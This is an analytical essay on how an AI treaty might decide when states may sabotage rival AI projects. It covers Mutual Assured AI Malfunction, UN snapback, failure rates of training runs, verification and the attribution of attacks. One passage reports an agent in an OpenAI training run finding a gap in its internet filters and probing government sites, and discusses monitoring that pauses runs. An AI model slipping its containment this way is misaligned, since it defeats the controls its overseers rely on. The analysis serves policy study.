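A discretionary trigger doesn't specify what the evidence must show to justify a response. MIRI's Article XII does, so although the attacking government weighs the evidence itself, others can later argue that it judged wrongly. Under a discretionary trigger, nobody can block a response if each state decides for itself, but the suspected state may be able to block any response if a common body such as the UN Security Council decides.

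### Clauses that make a state its own judge

Lawyers call a clause self-judging if it makes a state's own opinion the test. Two words can be enough, as in these invented versions of an exception:

> A Party may disable another Party's project when this is necessary to protect its essential security.
>
> A Party may disable another Party's project when it considers this necessary to protect its essential security.

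If a treaty lets a state take action that is "necessary", rather than action that "it considers" necessary, a court with jurisdiction can decide whether the action was necessary. The International Court of Justice did so in the Nicaragua case. A 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua made an exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The court contrasted this wording with the main world trade agreement, which allows action that a state "considers necessary", and found that mining Nicaragua's ports could not be justified as necessary.

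A tribunal may still have something to review even when a trigger uses the word "considers". In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could check whether there really was a war or similar emergency and whether Russia was acting in good faith. Beyond that, Russia could largely decide for itself what the emergency required. The United States has never accepted even this much review. When other panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it rejected the rulings and said it would keep the tariffs.

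An AI treaty could copy the panel's minimum and require an attacker to name the project and give a plausible reason in good faith. This rule would catch a government that destroyed a data centre full of shopping records, but few others, because almost any large training run could plausibly affect a rival's security.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal that relies on each state's own judgement is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argued that a powerful state will sabotage a rival's project rather than let it build AI that could either dominate that state or escape human control, and that a rival that expects this has less reason to start. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an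 American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

The trigger could hardly be more open. A state should expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder for the response:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and get into its devices and buildings.
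2. Covert saboteurs steal model weights, quietly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike those data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff.

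A ban on interference would outlaw nearly every step on MAIM's escalation ladder. At a listed site, the sample first-step clause would also outlaw much of the spying. MAIM's advocates want states to remain able to sabotage each other, so they propose different agreements. States would promise not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and to build them far from cities. They might also accept inspections and joint off-switches.

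*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but not so secure that rival governments couldn't watch and sabotage the projects. Doing both is hard, since criminals may find the same software flaw that a foreign agency relies on.

### A red line at fully automated research

Hendrycks has given a "fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of what should provoke sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this an intelligence recursion and distinguishes it from research in which AI merely assists people. It illustrates the idea with 10,000 hypothetical copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

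The line is still distinct by definition, because research that people partly carry out is not fully automated. But it is a much weaker practical trigger than it was in early 2025, because AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering depends on coding agents. Large fleets of agents are no longer unusual, so "thousands of AIs" excludes very little and the trigger depends almost entirely on the word "fully".

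That word probably sets the line too late. Let *h* be the share of research work that people still do, and let AI do the rest *s* times faster than people would. If the two kinds of work follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

If *s* is 100, the speed-up is about 2 when people do half the work, 9 when they do a tenth and 50 when they do a hundredth. A laboratory that leaves a tenth of the work to people gets nearly the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, without crossing their red line. Other limits, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, would also slow real research. But a government that waited for full automation could miss most of the acceleration, and a developer could put off full automation indefinitely by having one employee approve each new design.

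The obvious fix is to set the trigger at a given share of research done by AI, such as half, but there is no agreed way to measure that share. It could mean half the code, half the working hours or half the good ideas, and AI could reach these points years apart. The records needed to check any of them belong to the developer.

### What critics said about MAIM

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the problem of "salami slicing", in which a developer can advance in steps so small that none clearly justifies an attack. It also objects that a model built to be better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too, and that developers can improve a model considerably after training, so a rival can't tell acceptable projects from threatening ones by what the developer set out to do. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that no step towards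 superintelligence is as unmistakable as a nuclear missile launch.

MIRI also found the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But the state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, particularly if rivals can't reliably observe each other's progress, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues.

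The other main criticism is that the threat may not be believable. MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers can restart from a checkpoint. It notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept going at a slower pace. The exercises are a small sample of people playing a game, but there is a fairly strong argument that a government expecting permanent dominance from superintelligence won't give it up to avoid a delay.

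Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim can deter the saboteur. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might well prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either power going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for when a rival's AI is evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

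If so, the threat is most believable when it comes latest, and that may also be when it is most dangerous. Two of the same researchers had defended MAIM a year earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), but warned that it would become unstable if AI projects grew so resistant to hacking that only missiles could stop them.

### The reply from MAIM's side

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja replied that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, since most projections put months or years between its start and superintelligence. They also argued that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. They added that laws also use vague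 words such as "reasonable", and people manage to obey them.

Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rejected the comparison with nuclear retaliation. MAIM is preemptive, so it doesn't depend on surviving a first strike or on knowing who carried out an attack. To be deterred, a developer only needs to fear losing its project, whoever is responsible. A rival that continues anyway must spend money on defences that it could have spent on research.

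The point about preemption is fair, and it refutes much of Wildeford and Delaney's comparison. It does not refute their point about credibility, because a state that sabotages an American project still has to worry about what America will do next.

The argument from the word "reasonable" is much weaker. People accept that word because a court eventually applies it and the parties accept the ruling. This dependence on courts was also the difficulty with moving Kaplow's standards into treaties. Under MAIM, the accuser both applies the standard and carries out the penalty. The power grid is also a poor parallel, because a government that plans to black out another country knows it is being hostile, whereas a company that automates its research may see this as only ordinary business.

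Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that where other communication fails, a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with the second step of the ladder, covert attacks, which *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends partly because training runs are unpredictable and failures have innocent explanations. A developer that blames a failure on a software bug will not see it as a warning, and will probably fix the bug and carry on.

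### Announcing a vague threshold

Some supporters of deterrence favour deliberate vagueness. They argue that a precise threshold invites a rival to go right up to it and forces the state that set it to act or lose face. Under one proposal, France, the UK and other European states would announce in advance that they might act against dangerous AI projects, without saying exactly when. Possible triggers include automating a substantial part of AI research outside an international project, or revealing too little about how a country uses its compute. The response would begin with market restrictions, with missiles as a last resort, and the Europeans would offer cooperation at the same time.

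A vague line can deter more than a precise one. Suppose a project is worth as many points as the level it reaches, from 0 to 100, but nothing if a rival destroys it for reaching a certain line. If the developer knows the line is at 70, it stops at 69. Now suppose the line is hidden and equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, which still averages 70. At any level *x* above 40, the project survives with probability (100 − *x*) / 60, so its expected value is *x*(100 − *x*) / 60. That is highest at 50, so the developer stops there, 19 levels earlier.

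Even if the developer stops at 50, there is a one-in-six chance that the line was lower and the rival attacks. If the developer misreads the signals and thinks the line lies between 60 and 100, it will go to 60, and the chance of an attack rises to one in three. If the developer had known the line, there would have been no attack in either case. So ambiguity encourages restraint but leads to some conflicts that neither side wanted, and it works badly when governments misread each other.

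*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect governments to misread their rivals. Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities is the main danger. Karl Mueller, another contributor, writes that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than its actual abilities. A government might therefore attack to prevent a decisive advantage that was never possible. Mueller also notes that China might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case an American government expecting sabotage would be misreading Beijing.

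Governments can make such mistakes about things far easier to identify than an AI model. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before the mistake came to light. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which mentions four anonymous sources in its summary of the story, says that an analyst had misidentified the cargo. A suspicion about a training run would be harder to settle, because there is no cargo to inspect.

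### Findings by the Security Council

A common body could at least check one government's suspicions against another's. The most powerful existing example is the UN Security Council, which determines under Article 39 of the UN Charter whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". After such a finding, the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force.

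The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has read the phrase broadly. In 1992 it found a threat in Libya's failure to renounce terrorism, after investigators had linked Libyan agents to the bombing of two airliners. In 2014 it described the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security, though no government had started the epidemic. The Council could say the same of a training run, even if the developer meant no harm. It could also authorise a strike on a state that never joined the AI treaty. Neither a treaty's own exception nor the law of self-defence can easily cover these two cases.

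*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) relies on the Security Council in this way. The draft bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's later drafts do, and regulates those above 10^21. Under Article II(5), parties must report to the Council any individual or group they suspect of developing or using "highly dangerous" AI, or of trying to. Requiring only suspicion is sensible because a report harms nobody.

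Miotti's draft leaves the response to a report entirely to the Council. It sets no deadline for a decision and no standard of evidence. It includes plans for an enforcement agency but leaves its creation to later negotiations. Parties are to settle disagreements about a case by negotiation or other peaceful means. The trigger for acting on a report is therefore as open to judgement as the one in Article 39, although the duty to report is close to a rule.

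Most of the important cases then depend on the veto. A finding needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States) can block it by voting against. Council members must abstain from certain votes on disputes in which they are involved, but not from votes on sanctions or force. If an American company began a forbidden run, the United States could veto a finding that it was a threat, and China could do the same for a Chinese company, so the trigger would fail in the two countries where it is most likely to be needed.

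A permanent member can also protect other states. The Council voted unanimously to impose sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006. In May 2022, 13 members voted to tighten the sanctions after new missile tests, but China and Russia vetoed the resolution. In March 2024, Russia also vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance. Vetoing monitoring may do more damage in the long run than vetoing sanctions, because it removes the evidence that later findings would depend on.

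Under Miotti's draft, a state that reported a dangerous project and then faced a veto could either do nothing or act without permission, though its report would still put the accusation on record.

### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with the veto by turning it round. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and UN sanctions on it ended. The United States and its allies wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed that. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore set out a procedure that became known as snapback:

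1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that *continues* the relief from sanctions.
3. If it doesn't, the earlier sanctions resolutions apply again.

Any permanent member can veto the resolution in the second step, and that veto restores the sanctions, although a veto would normally prevent them. A participant such as France could therefore bring the sanctions back alone, against the wishes of the other 14 members.

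The resolution does not define "significant non-performance". A state can give notice if it "believes" this has occurred, without a finding from inspectors. The deal included a dispute procedure lasting about a month, which Iran argued the Europeans had not completed, but nobody had the power to rule that a breach was too small to count.

The first attempt to use snapback failed over a different word, "participant". The United States left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Security Council of Iranian non-performance, claiming that it was still a participant because the resolution named it as one. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost everyone else ignored the declaration. Even if a trigger lets one state judge the facts, the other states still have to agree that this state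 has the right to use it.

France, Germany and the UK made the second attempt on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, clearly exceeding the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. Iran replied that it had begun to exceed the limits only after the United States abandoned the deal. This had no bearing on the trigger, which depended only on the accused state's own performance.

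The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but no agreement followed. On 19 September, four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months also failed. Both resolutions fell well short of the nine votes they needed to pass, so no permanent member had to use its veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

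Snapback thus worked as designed, in a narrow sense. The European Union restored its own sanctions the next day, but Russia and China called the procedure invalid and refused to recognise the result. Iran had agreed on a plan with the inspectors in early September but declared it void in November. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran three months later. Snapback didn't bring the inspectors back, and its contribution to the war is hard to judge because both countries had already bombed Iran in June 2025.

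The Europeans also acted under a deadline. The power to invoke snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, 51 days after they used it, whatever Iran did. An AI treaty should probably avoid such an expiry date, because it pushes states to act by the calendar instead of on the evidence.

### Snapback in an AI treaty

An AI treaty could use the same procedure, and a great deal would depend on what snaps back. This invented clause removes a site's protection:

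> When a Party notifies the Council that it believes another Party has significantly failed to perform this treaty, the ban on interference ceases to protect that Party's registered sites after 30 days, unless the Council decides otherwise.

If the United States and China both had a veto in the Council, either could end the other's protection at will. The ban would in effect only require 30 days' notice before an attack. The victim would presumably end the attacker's protection in return, leaving each side free to destroy the other's compute. The delay would also be too long for a real emergency, since the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could finish half of their 60-day run before the Council's time was up.

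Restoring restrictions on chip sales would be a safer consequence. A mistaken notification would then cost money, but governments could reverse the restrictions. The drafters could also narrow "significant non-performance" by requiring a report from the treaty's technical body that a listed limit had been passed or that inspectors had been refused entry. One state could still activate the trigger alone, but only with such a report. Iran was the only target of snapback under the 2015 deal, whereas the United States and China could each use this trigger and have it used against them, which might make them more careful about the wording.

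### How many states should hold the trigger

The best argument for discretion is that drafters can't foresee what dangerous AI development will look like. Miotti expects developers to need less and less computation for the same abilities, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP that seems cautious today may miss a dangerous run in a few years. A body with discretion can act on such a run without waiting for the treaty to be amended.

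The risk of error depends heavily on how many states can act alone. Suppose five states can each disable a project on their own judgement, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent in a year and 64 per cent in ten years. If three of the five must agree, the chance of disabling a project by mistake falls below one in 10,000 a year.

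But requiring agreement makes a real danger easier to miss. If each of five states has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the danger, at least one will do so 99 per cent of the time, but three or more will do so only 68 per cent of the time. That second figure drops to 48 per cent if one of the five is the suspect and always votes no, and to zero if the suspect has a veto. Governments that share intelligence will also tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring agreement protects against error less well than these figures suggest.

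A treaty can set different voting thresholds for different responses. Under one proposal, about 30 per cent of members could activate joint off-switches, so that no state could act alone and no small group could shield a project. A threshold this low suits a shutdown that members can reverse the next day. It would be reckless for missile strikes, where a much larger majority, excluding both the accuser and the accused, would be easier to justify.

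## Detecting interference and proving who did it

A state or council can decide how to respond to an attack only after someone has detected it. Attacks on training runs are hard to detect because large runs break down several times a day even without foreign interference.

### How often runs fail anyway

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training run for Meta's Llama 3 models stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stoppages. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run's speed also varied by 1 or 2 per cent with the time of day, because midday heat affected the chips.

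Newer clusters still fail often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta job on about 32,000 chips, and estimates that a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of only 504 chips. If Meta's servers hold eight chips each, all these figures work out to roughly 0.3 to 0.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 chips.

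At one failure every 18 minutes, the 100,000-chip run in the earlier example would fail 80 times a day. If the faults are independent, that count would typically vary by about nine in either direction by chance. A saboteur who caused five extra failures a day therefore could not be detected from any single day's total, though a month of records would make the rise fairly clear. The usual restart procedure takes up to ten minutes at this scale, so the developer would lose about 8 per cent of its productive time to those five failures.

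Salpekar and colleagues assigned a cause to 99 per cent of the interruptions in the 32,000-chip job, but most of their causes are the names of parts, such as memory or a network cable. A part that somebody had tampered with would probably be recorded in the same way as one that failed on its own. Meta also has a diagnostic tool that identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 failures that its engineers had deliberately caused. The tool can locate a broken server in seconds, but it wasn't built to show whether someone broke it on purpose.

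Operators also have little reason to find the exact cause of a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 778,135 training jobs over three months at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Most failures produced an error message within about a minute, but more than a tenth of the incidents gave no clear signal, such as when a job hung. The same symptom could also have different causes. Of 26 hangs in ByteDance's largest jobs over one month, the engineers traced 21 to the infrastructure and five to users' code. When the cause is unclear, ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines and restarts the job, because finding the exact fault would leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

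Restarting a failed job is sensible engineering, but it is bad for collecting evidence. *Leto* (2026) cites a finding that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large ByteDance jobs. In such cases nobody has to replace or examine anything, and the contents of the machine's memory may be lost. Slowdowns are harder to notice than stoppages. According to *MCCL* (2026), slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, while the affected parts keep working.

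### When the developer stops the run

A training run can also stop because its owner stopped it. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

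The public learned of the pause about five days after the incident. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (AP, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to have to pause again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), but OpenAI announced this only on 23 October (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). For those three weeks, anyone who relied on public statements would have thought that OpenAI's most advanced training was still on hold.

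A foreign intelligence agency could have misread both periods. In the first, a sudden halt could have looked like sabotage. In the second, OpenAI would have seemed to be complying if a treaty had required a pause. Satellite pictures might not have helped much, since a company that pauses one kind of work can use the same chips for another.

Safety rules may make unexplained halts more common. After an earlier two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI adopted monitoring tools meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This is a good precaution against dangerous AI, but a saboteur could exploit it by making a harmless model appear to misbehave. The developer might then halt its own run, and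 the halt would be recorded as an authorised decision.

### What an alert is worth

The earlier point about false findings applies especially to training runs, because ordinary faults are so common. Suppose one fault in 1,000 is sabotage, and a test of the logs after each fault detects 90 per cent of sabotage but wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary faults.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged fault really is sabotage. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds before the test by the strength of the evidence:

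odds after the alert = odds before × (chance of an alert if sabotage ÷ chance of an alert if ordinary)

Before the test, the odds that a fault is sabotage are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, which makes them 90 to 999, a probability of about 8 per cent. Over 60 days, the 100,000-chip run would have about 4,800 faults, of which roughly five would be sabotage. The test would flag four of those five and 48 ordinary faults.

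| Change to the example | Chance that an alert means sabotage |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The test catches 99% of sabotage instead of 90% | 9% |
| Better logs cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% | 47% |
| A second, independent test of the same quality also gives an alert | 89% |
| The second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 14% |
| One fault in 10 is sabotage, with the original test | 91% |

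Reducing false alarms changes the result a great deal, while catching more sabotage hardly changes it. Better logs reduce false alarms by letting engineers rule out innocent causes, such as a known software bug or an employee's mistake. A second test reduces them even more if it is independent of the first, but it adds little if both tests read the same corrupted log file or mistake the same faulty firmware for an intruder. Requiring two alerts also means missing more attacks, since two independent tests would both catch only 81 per cent of them.

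The last row is the most worrying for a treaty. A government that believes its rival constantly attacks its data centres may start from odds of one in ten and will treat a single alert as near proof, while a neutral state that starts from one in 1,000 will treat the same alert as probably nothing. Both are reasoning correctly from different starting odds, and a treaty body can narrow that gap by publishing the ordinary failure rates of registered sites.

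### What inspectors could establish

Inspections, chip-use monitoring and shared logs could supply much of the missing evidence. But each also reveals information to the state doing the checking, which may be the state the owner fears most.

| Method | What it could establish | What it leaves open | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, whether they work, and what damage they have suffered | What the chips were computing | The site's layout, equipment and physical defences |
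| Chip-use monitoring | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Work on chips that nobody declared | The size and timing of training runs, and possibly code |
| Shared access logs | When an account entered a system and what it did | Who was using the account, and whether an intruder altered the log | Security tools, staff routines and weak points |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says states could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips at a site and install cameras to check that none left. After a suspected attack, they could also confirm that a data centre was out of service, which would be useful under an effects-based trigger.

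Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One method is compute accounting, in which the owner records every job and the verifier checks that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. At the speed used in earlier examples, a run at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the verifier would have to account for more than 90 per cent of them. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would have to account for 99 per cent. The largest sites therefore need the most complete records, which are also the ones their owners most want to keep secret.

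To check that the register is accurate, a verifier could rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but nobody has built such a data centre. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that a verifier could reliably identify a job from outside signs such as power use if a government were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have a link fast enough to send out text but too slow to share the results of training with other groups. This approach would require access to the building but not to the code.

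Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to check jobs while revealing very little. It works in four steps:

1. Equipment in the owner's data centre turns the code and data of each job into a short string, called a cryptographic commitment. The string fixes what the data were without showing them.
2. The owner later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected and helped to secure.
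3. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier commitment, then test whether the job obeyed the treaty.
4. Only the result of the test leaves the building.

Some AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Another option is to put recording devices in the network, which Harack and colleagues think might take as little as several months of focused work. Adding new mechanisms to the chips themselves would take years, and nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify compliance with rules about data centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also concluded that most of the methods they studied needed years of research.

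Commitments might also help enforce the ban on interference. A victim has reason to produce evidence, but also to exaggerate it. If each registered site sent the treaty body a commitment to its access logs every hour, the owner could later disclose the relevant pages and prove that nobody had rewritten them after the incident. The commitments would reveal nothing about the logs until there was an incident to investigate. They wouldn't prove that the logs were true when the site recorded them. An intruder with enough control could have deleted entries before the site sent the commitment, and a dishonest owner could have staged the break-in.

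### Whether rivals can watch each other without inspections

If states won't accept inspectors, they have to rely on satellites and spies. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that, for four reasons, relying on them isn't good enough for a system of deterrence by sabotage such as MAIM.

Chips, computing power and data centres are visible, but Arnold doubts that they predict progress well. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts that are over before anyone has interpreted the evidence. The work is also hard to monitor because it is spread over many laboratories and sites, with at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. Spying may also cause a conflict, because an agency that watches a rival's project closely enough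 to judge its progress could also steal it.

Arnold describes two resulting errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design. If each government knows the other is prone to the first error, it also has a reason to strike first.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that poor visibility is dangerous. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would reduce it by pushing states towards inspections. They also think rivals would have time to detect fully automated AI research before it produced superintelligence.

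This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but it only weakly answers Arnold's main point because, as MIRI objected, states would need the inspections first. The OpenAI pause slightly supports Arnold. OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, in an open society with a free press, and outsiders still didn't know for three weeks whether it was training its best models.

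R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market American think tank, goes further and opposes any binding AI agreement. It argues that an AI programme that complies with a treaty is indistinguishable from one that violates it. Its main cautionary example is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly broke on a huge scale.

R Street is probably right about what satellites can show, but much less likely to be right about inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure is little evidence of how a treaty with inspectors would fare. R Street also says that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, which naval treaties limited. Training compute is a reasonable candidate. It measures danger badly, as the DeepSeek example shows, but tonnage was also an imperfect measure of a fleet's strength. A party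 that hides 100,000 chips also has to hide their power supply.

### From a machine to a state

A victim that is confident somebody attacked its training run still has to work out who did it. It may trace the intrusion to a server within hours, but the server might belong to a hospital in a third country that the attackers had also broken into.

Investigators also try to identify an intruder by comparing the code with code from earlier attacks, tracing payments for rented servers and noting the hours when the intruder was active. Intruders can fake all of this evidence. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some of its code resembled tools used by North Korean hackers. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then found that a piece of data identifying the code's origin didn't match the rest of the program, so somebody had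 apparently planted it to blame North Korea. In October 2020, the United States charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack. A state that retaliated in the first week might have punished the wrong country, but waiting for the charges would have delayed its response by more than two and a half years.

Governments sometimes have much better evidence, such as intercepted messages or their own access to the attackers' computers. They rarely publish it, because that would show the attackers how the evidence was obtained, so other treaty members have to decide whether to believe the accuser. A missile strike is usually easier to attribute, since radar can track the missile and investigators can examine the debris.

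Even when investigators can name the hackers, they still have to connect them to a government. Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for its own agencies and for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice reads "control" narrowly, requiring the state to have had effective control over the particular operation. In the Nicaragua case, it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels and helped choose targets, but it didn't hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses. In 1999, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

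The narrow test makes it easier for governments to avoid responsibility for attacks by hackers for hire. A state could pay a group's salaries, give it stolen passwords and let it choose which AI company to attack. Unless the victim could prove that the state instructed the group to carry out that attack or controlled it, the state would probably not be responsible.

An AI treaty could partly avoid the problem by adding a duty that is easier to test, as in this invented clause:

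> When an intrusion into a registered site passes through computers in a Party's territory, that Party shall preserve the relevant records and provide them to the technical body within ten days of a request.

A state that refused to hand over its records would breach this clause whether or not it had ordered the attack. The duty would often fall on innocent countries whose computers the attackers had used, but they would lose only some time and privacy. A guilty state could forge its records, but they would have to match those of every other country on the attack's route.

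### How much proof is enough

International law has no single standard of proof for accusations between states. In 1949, the International Court of Justice ruled on a case about mines that had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel, off Albania. The court accepted indirect evidence if it left "no room for reasonable doubt". It also allowed Britain to draw inferences more freely, because Albania controlled the territory where the direct evidence would have been. The same reasoning would help a victim of hacking, since only the accused state knows what orders it gave.

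A later case shows how much proof the court can require from a state that has already used force. In 1987 and 1988, the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a tanker under the American flag and a mine damaged an American warship. The US had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003), the court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It also found that the United States hadn't proved that Iran fired the missile. The judgment came 15 years after the attacks. The United States had physical weapons to examine, which will usually be better evidence than anything recovered from a hacked server.

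A treaty could set different standards of proof for different responses. Reasonable suspicion might be enough to request logs or an inspection, and a finding that the accused state was more likely than not responsible might support a public accusation. A response that damages another state's property should require much stronger evidence, because a victim that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law even if its mistake was honest.

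### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that states don't always attack less when their victims get better at noticing attacks.

In their model, at most one of several possible attackers gets a chance to attack, and it knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal that may point to the right attacker, point to the wrong one or show nothing. The signal may also point to a state when nobody has attacked. The defender wants to punish the guilty state and not an innocent one, so it retaliates only if the signal makes a suspect's guilt likely enough. Each attacker compares its gain from attacking with how much more punishment it can expect than if it didn't attack.

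The attackers affect each other even if they never communicate. In an invented example, the evidence identifies the right one of two suspects, State B and State C, 80 per cent of the time. If both attack equally often, evidence against B means that B is guilty with 80 per cent probability. If C starts attacking three times as often as B, that probability falls to 57 per cent, because more of the evidence against B now comes from C's attacks. A defender that demands 75 per cent certainty will then stop punishing B, so B will become more aggressive.

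In this model, it always helps to reduce false alarms, or to detect more attacks without making the attackers harder to tell apart. Replacing wrong identifications with no identification also helps. If C's attacks no longer produce evidence against B, the remaining evidence against B is more reliable, and the defender can act on it.

Other improvements can lead the defender to detect more attacks but deter fewer. Suppose the defender's sensors at first catch only B's attacks. Any trace they find must come from B, so the defender retaliates. New sensors then catch C's attacks too, but the traces look the same. If B and C attack equally often, there is now a 50 per cent chance that B left any given trace, which is too low for the defender to punish anyone.

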